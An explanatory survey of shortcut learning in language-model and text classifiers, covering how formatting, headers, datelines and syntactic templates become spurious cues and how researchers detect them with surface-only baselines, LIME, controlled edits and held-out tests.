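# Formatting, boilerplate and template shortcuts in language-model classifiers, and how to detect them

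## What a formatting shortcut is and how researchers look for one

A text classifier is a program that gives each text a label, such as spam or not spam, harmful or harmless, or written by a person or by a machine. Many classifiers are now language models, or small models built on one, and they learn from labelled examples. The examples don't specify which property of the text the label stands for. If the harmful texts in the training data come from one website and the harmless ones from another, a classifier can learn to recognise the websites by their headers and line breaks and still get an excellent test score.

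Shortcut learning predates language models and also occurs outside text. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across machine learning. In one, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly at hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A text classifier can use the header on a newsgroup post in the same way.

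A *cue* is any property of a text that helps predict its label in a given dataset. Many cues are in the *surface form*, which is everything about a text except what it says, such as line breaks, markup, punctuation, length and layout. Others are *boilerplate*, stock text that repeats across documents from one source, such as a header, a dateline or a signature. A *template* is a fixed pattern of layout or sentence structure filled with different content, such as a question followed by four lettered options. A cue becomes a *shortcut* when it predicts the label in the training data, is not part of what the label means, and a model relies on it. A model can ignore many of the cues in a dataset, and those cues are not shortcuts for that model.

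### A header worth 95%

Take 1,000 posts, half from class A and half from class B. A certain header line appears in 95% of the A posts and 5% of the B posts. The rule "header means A, no header means B" gets 475 of the 500 A posts right and 475 of the 500 B posts, so its accuracy is 95%, and it has not read a word of any post. In general, if the header appears in a share *a* of class A and a share *b* of class B, the rule's accuracy on balanced data is

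$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a + 1 - b).$$

If someone gathers new posts so that the header is equally common in both classes, then *a* equals *b*, and the accuracy is 50% whatever value they share.

The shortcut does more harm if the words are informative too. Suppose the words of a post point to the right class 80% of the time, independently of the header. The header then gives odds of 19 to 1 and the words give odds of 4 to 1, so a classifier that combined both perfectly would follow the header whenever they disagreed, making the same decisions as the header rule. Reading the words would improve its confidence estimates but not its accuracy. On the new posts it would still follow the header and score 50%, while a classifier that used only the words would score 80%.

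Most studies report one of two other measures, AUC or macro-F1. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The header rule has an AUC of 0.95 on the original posts. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, with each class weighted equally. The F1 score of a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For class A, precision is the share of texts labelled A that really are A, and recall is the share of A texts that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 is low when a classifier puts nearly everything in one class. If the header appears in 95% of both classes, the rule labels nearly every text A. Accuracy is then 50%, but F1 is 0.66 for A and 0.09 for B, so macro-F1 drops to 0.37.

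### Style, and plain sensitivity to formatting

Some surface cues are legitimate evidence rather than shortcuts. People and language models may really write differently, and a detector of machine-written text can reasonably use those differences. To tell whether a cue is a shortcut, it helps to ask whether it would still predict the label in texts collected another way. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) formally defines a dataset artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the dataset at hand but would not do so in an ideal sample from the true task.

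Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found both kinds of cue in collections of scientific abstracts. In some collections, the human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine-written ones were single blocks of text. A different download script would have erased that difference. In others, the two classes differed in average word length, which reformatting cannot remove. They count that difference as legitimate signal, but warn that even real stylistic features can reverse direction from one setting to another. The test therefore settles the clear cases but leaves others uncertain, partly because nobody has the ideal sample to check against.

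Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) argues that researchers often invoke "spurious correlations" without defining them, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds two competing definitions, one causal (the feature does not cause the label) and one based on robustness (the feature is brittle under attack). For formatting, the most practical distinction comes from Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, who distinguish the probability of necessity from the probability of sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. A header scores close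 to zero on both. Removing it from a post about hockey, for example, does not change the topic. Deleting the word "not" often changes the correct label, though its presence alone does not determine that label, so a good model must take "not" into account but should ignore the header.

Sensitivity to formatting is different from a shortcut, because a model's output may change with the layout even when the layout predicts no label. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, gave four language models the same questions in five different wrappers, such as plain text or a request for an answer in JSON (a structured data format). Averaged over seven tasks, the accuracy gap between the best and worst wrappers was 0.76 for Phi-4 and 0.02 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Much of this gap came from scoring. Under the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 began 85% of its outputs with a Markdown code marker, and the scoring script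 could extract an answer from only 2.8% of them. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found a similar effect on a science-question benchmark. With rigid scoring, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across twelve prompt templates was 0.28, but it fell to 0.005 when another language model judged the answers. Both results matter to anyone who runs benchmarks, but neither shows a shortcut, because no format was tied to a particular answer.

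### Why training finds shortcuts and a random test set misses them

Training favours the header in the example because it is highly predictive, a single feature captures it, and it looks the same in every text, while the meaning of a post is spread over hundreds of words. Geirhos and colleagues point to two parts of the usual training method. Cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. Stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, also tends to find simple functions. Networks therefore tend to learn easy patterns first, and once the header is enough to classify 95 posts in 100 correctly, the few remaining errors do little to make the network learn anything else.

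The standard test doesn't expose this. The model is scored on a random part of the data set aside before training. Because the split is random, the header appears in about 95% of class A test posts and 5% of class B test posts, just as in the training posts, so the header rule scores about 95% on the test too.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem: training a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can classify these pictures: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or using position. All three do well on a random test set, so that test can't show which rule the network learned. The network had learned position, and when the researchers moved the objects, its accuracy fell to chance.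 More data of the same kind would not have helped, because every new picture would have had the same pattern.

Researchers therefore need other evidence, and the kind they need depends on their claim. The weakest claim is that the cue is in the data. A stronger claim is that a model uses the cue, and a still stronger one is that this use explains the model's failures. Researchers quite easily move from one claim to the next without the further evidence it needs.

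### Is the cue in the data?

Counting is enough here. For a single cue, researchers often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. In that task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The header in the example above would have an odds ratio of 361.

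Researchers can test many cues at once with a *surface-only classifier*, a simple model that receives only formatting and punctuation counts. Its score measures how well the labels can be predicted without reading the text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's version is a logistic regression on 27 numbers per document, including the rates of newlines, digits and capital letters and the average sentence length. In *CrisisFake* (2026), which studies the detection of AI-generated posts about disasters, seven surface features gave an AUC of 0.784 for distinguishing factual human and AI posts, compared with 0.733 for the main classifier, which received the text.

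An older, related method is the partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes how researchers choose one part of the input, train a new model from scratch on that part alone, and test it on the same part. If a model can label the relation between two sentences after seeing only one of them, the dataset can be partly solved without comparing the two. A low score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because other kinds of cues may remain.

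All of this is evidence about data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that the baseline is a different model from the one under suspicion, so its success cannot show what the suspected model does.

### Does the model use it?

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model that sees the full input relies only on cues in the hypothesis. On SNLI, another inference dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis reached 70% accuracy, so the hypotheses did contain cues to the label. They then took examples that such hypothesis-only models got right, left the hypothesis unchanged, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on these cues would have kept its old answer. The full model gave the new correct label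 in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% when the label went from neutral to entailment. The title's "they don't" is therefore a little too strong, but the full model clearly used the premise more than the baseline had suggested.

Several tools help researchers check whether a classifier uses a formatting cue. One is *attribution*, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Researchers compute these scores after training, with methods such as LIME, Shapley values or integrated gradients. If a header repeatedly gets the highest scores, the classifier may be relying on it as a shortcut. Attributions are useful at the start of a search because they take little compute and researchers don't have to guess the cue beforehand. But the scores are estimates, and each set explains only one prediction, so researchers need another test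 to confirm a suspected shortcut.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes from a text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a text had a header, the activations contain that information, but the model's decision may not depend on it. The same uncertainty applies to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. Researchers also use probes as classifiers in their own right, for example to flag malicious prompts, and then the probe itself may have learned the shortcut.

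The most direct evidence comes from a *controlled edit*, which changes one property of a text and leaves the others alone, to see whether the prediction changes. Formatting can be edited without changing the words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy accept an edit only if the old and new versions contain the same letters and digits in the same order. They pair the controlled edit with a *placebo edit*, an edit of the same kind that should not favour either class, because some classifiers change their predictions after any edit. Suppose that giving 100 correctly labelled machine-written texts the line breaks of human ones flips 30 predictions, and that giving them line breaks typical of machine texts flips 8. Only the difference, 22, counts as reliance on the cue.

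Edits to wording are harder to control. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model rewrite examples to remove a cue while keeping the correct label, and a second model check the result. In a manual audit, 94 of 100 accepted rewrites had kept their label. Of ten cues they had confirmed in MNLI, the language model BERT used nine and its close relative RoBERTa used six. Neither model used one pattern, with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it had an odds ratio of 10, so a cue's strength in the data is evidently a poor guide to whether a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava also concede that a rewrite cannot hold everything else in a sentence fixed, so a shift in the prediction is an upper bound on what the cue alone contributes.

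### Does its use explain the failures?

Researchers first need to find a case where the classifier fails, and the *held-out-source test* is a good way to do that. They train the classifier on all datasets but one and test it on the one left out, where anything peculiar to the training sources no longer helps. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applied this test to a classifier that detects malicious prompts from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The AUC was 0.997 on an ordinary test set and 0.912 with whole sources held out.

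Such a drop could come from a shortcut, but it could also have other causes, because a new source brings new topics, new vocabulary and perhaps a slightly different idea of what the label means. Joshi and colleagues give an example. Inference models tend to answer "entailment" when all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, and researchers often measure this tendency with HANS, a set of sentence pairs built for the purpose. RoBERTa-large scored 56% on the HANS pairs where "entailment" is wrong, but 94% on MNLI pairs with similarly high word overlap where "entailment" is also wrong. Most of the errors on HANS must therefore have come from something other than overlap, and Joshi and colleagues point to constructions such as passives that are rare in MNLI.

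To show that a cue explains a failure, researchers have to remove the cue and measure how much of the failure disappears. In the header example, suppose that retraining without headers raises accuracy on the new posts from 50% to 80%. The header then accounts for 30 points of the error, and the remaining 20 have another cause. In real cases, too, the cue usually explains only part of the failure. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the formatting before training, the generalisation gap of their detectors shrank from 0.32 to 0.22, a reduction of a little under a third.

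Researchers can apply the same subtraction to a model's success. When the classifier was rerun on the *CrisisFake* posts without their surface cues, its AUC fell from 0.733 to 0.594, a loss of 59.7% of its margin over guessing. That figure probably overstates the effect of formatting shortcuts, because the clean-up also removed nearly all hashtags, and a fondness for hashtags could be a real difference between the people and the machine.

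## Message headers and news datelines

In 20 Newsgroups, one of the best-known datasets in text classification, message headers can reveal the label. The dataset contains about 18,000 posts from 1993 on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Each post's label is the group it appeared in, such as sci.space or rec.sport.hockey, and the classifier's task is to predict the group from the text. The posts still have their headers, which list the sender's address, the subject, the sender's organisation and sometimes the name of the computer that sent the post. Many posts also end in a signature or quote long passages from earlier posts.

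### What the headers are worth

The version 1.9 documentation for scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, reports the effect on four of the groups: atheism, computer graphics, space and miscellaneous religion. The page, *Real world datasets*, uses a naive Bayes classifier, which weights each word for each group by how often it occurs there, then adds up the weights. With the posts left intact, the classifier's macro-F1 is 0.882. Stripping headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts lowers it to 0.773, and stripping them from the training posts as well gives 0.770.

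The figures differ between versions of the documentation. An early one, scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, reports 0.883, 0.784 and 0.732, which makes the last step appear to lower the score much more. But that page switches to a different kind of naive Bayes classifier for the last step and averages the F1 scores differently. Version 1.9 uses the same classifier throughout, so its figures are better to cite.

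Stripping only the test posts shows how much the trained classifier relied on the extra material, while stripping the training posts too shows how well a classifier can do if it never sees that material. Here the results are almost the same, probably because naive Bayes sets each word's weight more or less independently of the others, so the header words did not stop it from learning from the other words. A neural network that stops learning once it has an easy predictor could do much worse when only the test posts are stripped than when both sets are.

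The drop of 0.109 probably overstates the effect of irrelevant cues, because the filter also removes text about the topic. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* prints a sample post from the atheism group. The post's subject line mentions morality and political atheists, and much of its body quotes a debate about whether animals can act morally. The filter deletes both the subject line and the quotations, though a person sorting posts by topic would use them. The filter also uses simple rules that the documentation calls far from perfect, so some unwanted material may remain.

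Judging by its weights, the classifier almost certainly used some irrelevant cues. In the early documentation, the ten strongest words for atheism include "keith", "caltech", "livesey" and "sgi", which come from the names and e-mail addresses of two frequent posters. The ten for space include "henry", "toronto" and "alaska". In version 1.9, the same listing is mostly words like "the" and "of", though the explanation below it still describes names and headers. Testing only on posts written after the training posts did not help much, because the same people were still posting.

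### How LIME explains a prediction

Anyone can read the weights of a naive Bayes classifier, because each word has one weight per class. A random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, has no such list. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced an attribution method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", that needs only the classifier's outputs. It explains one prediction at a time, in four steps:

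1. Make many variants of the text by deleting words at random. Both the number of words to keep and the choice of words are random. One of LIME's creators gives an example in *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016: "I hate this movie" might become "I hate movie", "I this movie" or "I movie".
2. Run the classifier on every variant and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
3. Give each variant a weight according to its closeness to the original text, so that a variant with two words missing counts for more than one with most of its words missing.
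4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of a few words. The coefficient of each word is its attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\min_{g \in G}\ \bigl[\,\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)\,\bigr]$$

Here *x* is the text, *f* is the classifier and *g* is a candidate explanation from the set *G* of linear models. The first term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on the variants:

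$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each variant has two forms. The text *z* goes to the classifier, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros showing which words are present or missing. *D* is a distance between texts (here, cosine distance), and σ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. The second term, Ω(*g*), keeps the explanation short by being zero if *g* uses at most *K* words and infinite if it uses more.

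LIME approximates the minimum because finding it exactly would take too long. It selects *K* words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, then fits those words' coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 variants, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest.

The linear model is local, meaning it only has to match the classifier near one text, and a word that decides one prediction may not matter for the next. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even near that text, no short linear model will describe it well. Researchers have since tested attribution methods on cues they planted themselves.

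### Atheism, Christianity and the word "Posting"

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a support vector machine that classified posts from two of the newsgroups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The classifier got 94% of the held-out posts right, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The first two come from the header line "NNTP-Posting-Host", which names the computer that sent the post.

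The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. According to *LIME*, only two of the Christianity posts contained it. It also appeared in almost 20% of the test posts, again including only two from the Christianity group, so using the word improved the classifier's score on the ordinary test.

The word "Posting" alone cannot explain the whole score. By these figures, if the two groups were the same size, it would appear in about 43% of the atheism posts and well under 1% of the Christianity posts. A rule based only on that word would then be right about 71% of the time. The classifier also had other cues, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that even with the headers removed, it picked up the names of prolific posters.

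A LIME explanation is an estimate, but it is easy to check for a single post. The blog post does this with a random forest that scored 92.4% on the same two groups. The forest gave one post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME attributed 0.14 of this to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". If LIME was right, deleting both words would lower the probability to about 0.31, and it did. This controlled edit shows that the forest used the header in this post.

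To test whether the cues also explained failures elsewhere, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They compared the original support vector machine with one trained after they had removed many of the unhelpful words from the posts by hand.

| Training posts | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
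| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

On the web pages, the original classifier did little better than guessing, which would score 50%. Cleaning the training posts raised accuracy there by 11.7 points, so the removed words explain part of the failure. The classifier trained on cleaned posts still scored 19.6 points lower on web pages than on posts. Some of that gap may come from cues that the cleaning missed, and some from the difference between a web page and a contribution to an argument. The original classifier scored higher on the newsgroup posts, so anyone choosing by those scores would have picked the classifier that did worse on web pages.

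### Asking people to remove the bad words

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked whether people without training in machine learning could do the cleaning. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw ten posts, along with LIME's ten highest-scoring words for every post, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier.

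In the first round, 10 workers each produced one classifier. Five new workers then cleaned each of these, producing 50, and a third round produced 250. In one condition, workers saw ten randomly chosen posts. In the other, an algorithm chose ten posts whose explanations together covered as many of the classifier's important words as possible, so that workers did not keep seeing the same few words.

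Average accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose further when the algorithm chose the posts. The workers did not know the web pages existed, so they could not have tailored their choices to them. Each of the three rounds took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, or just under 11 minutes in total. Although the workers had only basic knowledge of religion, they largely agreed on which words to remove. When the algorithm chose the posts, they removed about 200 words in total, and 174 of these were selected by at least half of the workers.

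### The Reuters dateline

News agencies open their stories with a dateline, such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -". In ISOT, a widely used fake-news corpus, all 21,417 true articles come from Reuters, while the 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found "(Reuters)" in 99.21% of the true articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Looking for that one word gives an accuracy of 99.6% on balanced data, by the formula for the header rule.

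*FakeSwarm* (2023) had already reported that articles opening with Reuters were always true, and it removed the source from every text. None of the corpus's subject labels, such as "worldnews" and "left-news", occurs in both classes, and a classifier that Verma trained on the label alone got every test item right. *FakeSwarm* nevertheless describes these labels as useless for telling true articles from fake ones.

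To measure the dateline's contribution, Verma removed it and every other mention of Reuters, then retrained a logistic regression on word and word-pair counts. F1 for the fake class fell from 0.9935 to 0.9886, about 0.5 points. Removing only the duplicate articles lowered F1 by 0.7 points, because almost a fifth of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. With both changes, F1 was still 0.981.

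Verma removed the dateline from both the training and test articles, so the new classifier could learn other cues in its place. The small drop shows that the corpus has plenty of them, but the first classifier may still have relied on the dateline. Measuring how much it did would require removing the dateline from the test articles only, as scikit-learn did with the newsgroup headers.

The remaining cues are mostly differences in house style. Words that pointed to a true article included "said" and the days of the week, which agency reporters use constantly. Words that pointed to a fake one included "video" and "getty", which comes from Getty photo agency credits. When Verma deleted the 100 strongest words, F1 was still 0.960. Deleting 1,000 lowered it only to 0.926, so removing a short list of words would not have eliminated the cues. A classifier trained on just 543 articles reached 0.933.

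*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for classifiers trained to recognise sensitive cables among leaked US diplomatic cables. Many cables had their secrecy level written in the text, for instance as "(C)" for confidential at the start of a paragraph. A logistic regression scored 99.0% on the raw cables and 86.3% on a corpus cleaned of these markings. The cleaned corpus was a new, nearly balanced sample, so the markings may not account for the entire difference. Still, removing an obvious cue evidently lowers the score a lot only when the remaining cues are much weaker.

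### Did the classifiers learn anything about truth?

In the next tests, Verma varied the articles instead of the words. Classifiers trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones did almost as well as before, presumably because Reuters had not changed its style. As with the newsgroups, splitting by date did not reveal the shortcut.

Splitting the articles by subject revealed more. The true articles were about US politics in the training set and world news in the test set, and the fake articles also came from different subject categories. Fake articles were much rarer in this test set, which by itself lowers F1, so Verma also computed F1 with the original proportions restored. On that measure, the best linear classifier fell from 0.991 on the ordinary test to 0.943. DistilBERT, a small language model, fell from 0.999 to 0.689 and labelled nearly every article fake. Verma repeated the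 DistilBERT run with five random seeds, and it ranked the articles less well than the linear classifier every time.

This test was fairly lenient, since all the true articles still came from Reuters. A stricter test used LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On 1,267 of these statements, all three classifiers had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57 and were less accurate than labelling every statement true. Verma concludes that scores on ISOT measure how easy it is to separate sources and topics rather than how well a classifier can judge truth. That seems right, though text length may also explain the low scores on LIAR. The statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the articles, and a classifier trained on articles might do poorly on such short texts anyway.

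*SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for misinformation detection, describes testing a detector that had scored 0.995 on ISOT on full news stories from two outlets. Its accuracy was 0.727 on 100 true Reuters stories and 0.673 on 100 stories from the *New York Times*, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since accuracy fell so far even on Reuters stories, a change of source cannot fully explain the drop.

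### Cues that switch sides

Datelines are one cue in one corpus. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, looked for shortcuts in seven misinformation detectors on 16 datasets, though they did not test datelines. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rewrite true and false texts to give them a certain sentiment, tone or choice of words. They then tied this property to the label in training and reversed the link in testing. For example, false texts might be formal and true ones informal in training, and the other way round in testing.

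Reversing a cue is a harsher test than removing it. The imaginary header rule scores 50% when the header is equally common in both classes, but 5% when the classes swap headers. The five detectors trained on the data averaged between 77% and 80% accuracy without the planted cues, but between 6% and 19% when sentiment, tone or word choice was reversed. A detector that had learned nothing would have scored far higher, so these detectors must have been relying on the cue. Three of the five used methods designed to prevent this kind of bias.

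Wan and colleagues also had the language model imitate writers of different ages and genders. Human judges could not tell the imitations apart, so these rewrites gave the detectors almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%. The rewrites served roughly as a control, and the result suggests that rewriting alone did not cause the collapse.

Tests on sentiment classification provided more evidence. After training on texts with planted sentiment, one misinformation detector had partly become a sentiment classifier, improving by up to 26.7% at telling positive from negative texts in two separate sentiment datasets.

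These results show that a detector readily learns a strong cue, but real datasets rarely contain one so consistent. When Wan and colleagues used differences in sentiment, style or topic already in the datasets, reversing them usually lowered accuracy, but sometimes left it unchanged or raised it.

The other two detectors were language models given instructions but not trained on the datasets. Their accuracy hardly changed when the cues switched sides, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that these models may capture deeper meaning. A simpler explanation is that a model cannot have learned a dataset's shortcuts if it has not trained on that dataset. These models were also not very accurate, averaging 54% and 59% before any cue was planted.

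As a remedy, Wan and colleagues had a language model rewrite every text before the detector saw it, both in training and in use. When the planted cue was word choice, paraphrasing raised the accuracy of a BERT-based detector from 7% to 63%. When the cue was sentiment, paraphrasing raised it only from 9% to 15%, but summarising raised it to 40%. The better type of rewrite depended on the cue, and even 63% was well below the 78% that the same detector achieved without planted cues.

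### Why these cues were easy to find

"Posting" and "(Reuters)" are visible words, so they can appear in a list of weights or in an explanation from LIME. A reader who sees them there needs no expertise to know that they have nothing to do with the existence of God or the truth of a news story. A word like "said" is harder to judge, because careful attribution of statements might be a sign of good reporting. A line break would never appear in an explanation from LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to text, because their version deletes and scores only words.

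## Which cue a model learns when form and content coincide

In the newsgroup posts and the Reuters articles, many cues occurred together, so it was hard to tell which ones a classifier had used. Planting a cue, as Wan and colleagues did with sentiment and tone, makes this easier. If form and content predict the same label in training but disagree in testing, the model's answers show which one it learned.

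### "Honestly", Shakespeare and the smell of beer

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, an early collection of such tests, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted seven kinds of shortcut, which fall into three groups. The *occurrence* shortcuts are a single term, a set of 15 synonyms, and a category of words such as country names. The *style* shortcuts contrast formal with casual language, or Shakespeare's style with Hemingway's, in text rewritten by a language model. The *concept* shortcuts are subjects unrelated to the label. In beer reviews rated for palate, for example, remarks about aroma accompanied high ratings and remarks about appearance accompanied low ones.

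The single-term cue was the word "honestly", which the researchers added to Yelp reviews with a probability that rose in equal steps from 0 for one star to 1 for five stars. They could weaken the link by multiplying all the probabilities by a factor λ. A second test set reversed the order, so that one-star reviews always contained the word. They did the same with short texts expressing one of four emotions. On those texts, with the link at full strength, BERT's accuracy was 91% on the ordinary test and 20% on the reversed one. When the cue was formal or casual language, accuracy fell from 89% to 30%.

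Larger models were usually less affected, but on the Yelp reviews with "honestly", Llama2-13b's macro-F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.16, while the smaller Llama2-7b's fell only from 0.51 to 0.47. The smaller model did worse than BERT on the ordinary test, so it may look robust partly because it had learned less overall. Zhou and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to prevent shortcuts, and each worked against some cues but not others.

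### Sentence structure as a cue

A sentence's grammatical pattern is harder to spot than a word like "honestly". Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of part-of-speech tags that occur often in a dataset. "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle, and so does "Where is Rome situated?". They call a template τ spuriously predictive in a domain *d*, meaning a subject area, when it is much more common there than in the dataset as a whole:

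$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau).$$

To create such a link, they took pairs of names from a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia. Each pair had one of 17 relations, such as "country" for Paris and France, and other relations linked a work to its genre or a person to an occupation. Each relation had its own template. Country pairs always appeared in a sentence like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", while genre pairs appeared in a sentence with a different structure. The templates were deliberately vague, stating only that the two things were related, so that no single word would reveal the relation. In this dataset *P*(τ | *d*) is 1 for a relation's own template, while *P*(τ) averages 1/17, or about 0.06.

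Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 of these examples and asked the models to supply the second name. They tested five wordings of each template, both with pairs from the template's own relation and with pairs from another. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct answers for pairs from the template's own relation, then for pairs from another. The results are for the instruction-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

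| Wording | Example, from the country template | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
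| Disfluent | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | "a fundamental association exists between" | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the exact wording, putting a pair into another relation's template lowered the models' scores by 41 to 54 points, so the form of the sentence clearly affected the answer. Scores fell about as much for the versions without instruction tuning, and the largest models did no better than the smallest.

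It is less clear that the models were making a mistake. The wording was so vague that the template was the best sign of which relation a sentence was meant to express. Given Catalonia in the template for "instance of", the 7B model answered "province". The test counted this as wrong because the original pair was Catalonia and Spain, but "province" is a sensible answer because the template had always been used for "instance of" in training. The form had become part of the content, so the drop shows that the models learned what the templates stood for. It is weaker evidence about whether they would ignore a clearly worded question.

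Shaib and colleagues also argue that syntax can override meaning, because models scored as high on the antonym wordings as on the synonym ones. The country template is a poor example, because to "lack a detachment" is roughly to have an association, so the antonym version means nearly the same as the original. The disfluent wording is a better test, since it keeps the tag sequence but replaces the words with nonsense. A model that relied on the tags alone should still do well there, and the researchers themselves treat high scores on disfluent prompts as one sign of syntactic reliance. But the models scored 0.24 or less. One model did answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but such answers were rare. Perhaps the models had learned a frame of small words such as "is", "have" and "with", most of which the synonym and antonym versions keep and the nonsense version loses.

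The researchers then looked for the same effect outside their planted data, in FlanV2, a collection of training examples made by putting existing datasets into fixed instruction templates. They ran each input through every template, counting a template as in-domain for that input if the model answered correctly and cross-domain if it didn't. Then they reworded the templates and tested again. When they substituted synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain at classifying the sentiment of tweets, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36.

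This gap is weak evidence for a shortcut, because sensitivity to formatting alone would give the same result. A model that fails on an input under one template will often fail again under a close rewording of that template, whether or not the template was tied to a subject area. Shaib and colleagues also call the GPT-4o result speculative, but because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that GPT-4o trained on FlanV2.

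### Thirty-seven features, two at a time

Knowing that a model can learn a formal cue leaves open which cue it prefers when several would do. In 2026, another group of researchers compared 37 features by setting them against each other in pairs. Suppose the two features are language and code. Each can take two values, which gives four cells:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training, class X | Test only |
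| **English** | Test only | Training, class Y |

If class X contains only Spanish code and class Y only English prose, a classifier can separate them by language or by format. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code shows which cue it learned. In practice, the classifier put Spanish prose in X and English code in Y, so it had learned the language. Testing all four combinations of two cues is also useful for checking probes that look for signs of evaluation awareness.

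The 37 features ranged from surface marks, such as all capitals, a fixed opening sentence or a signature line, to content, such as harmful advice or false claims. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 gave usable grids. The researchers ran each grid in both arrangements, for example once with Spanish code against English prose and once with English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. A language model wrote most of the passages, and both classes drew on the same list of topics, so a classifier could not use topic to tell them apart.

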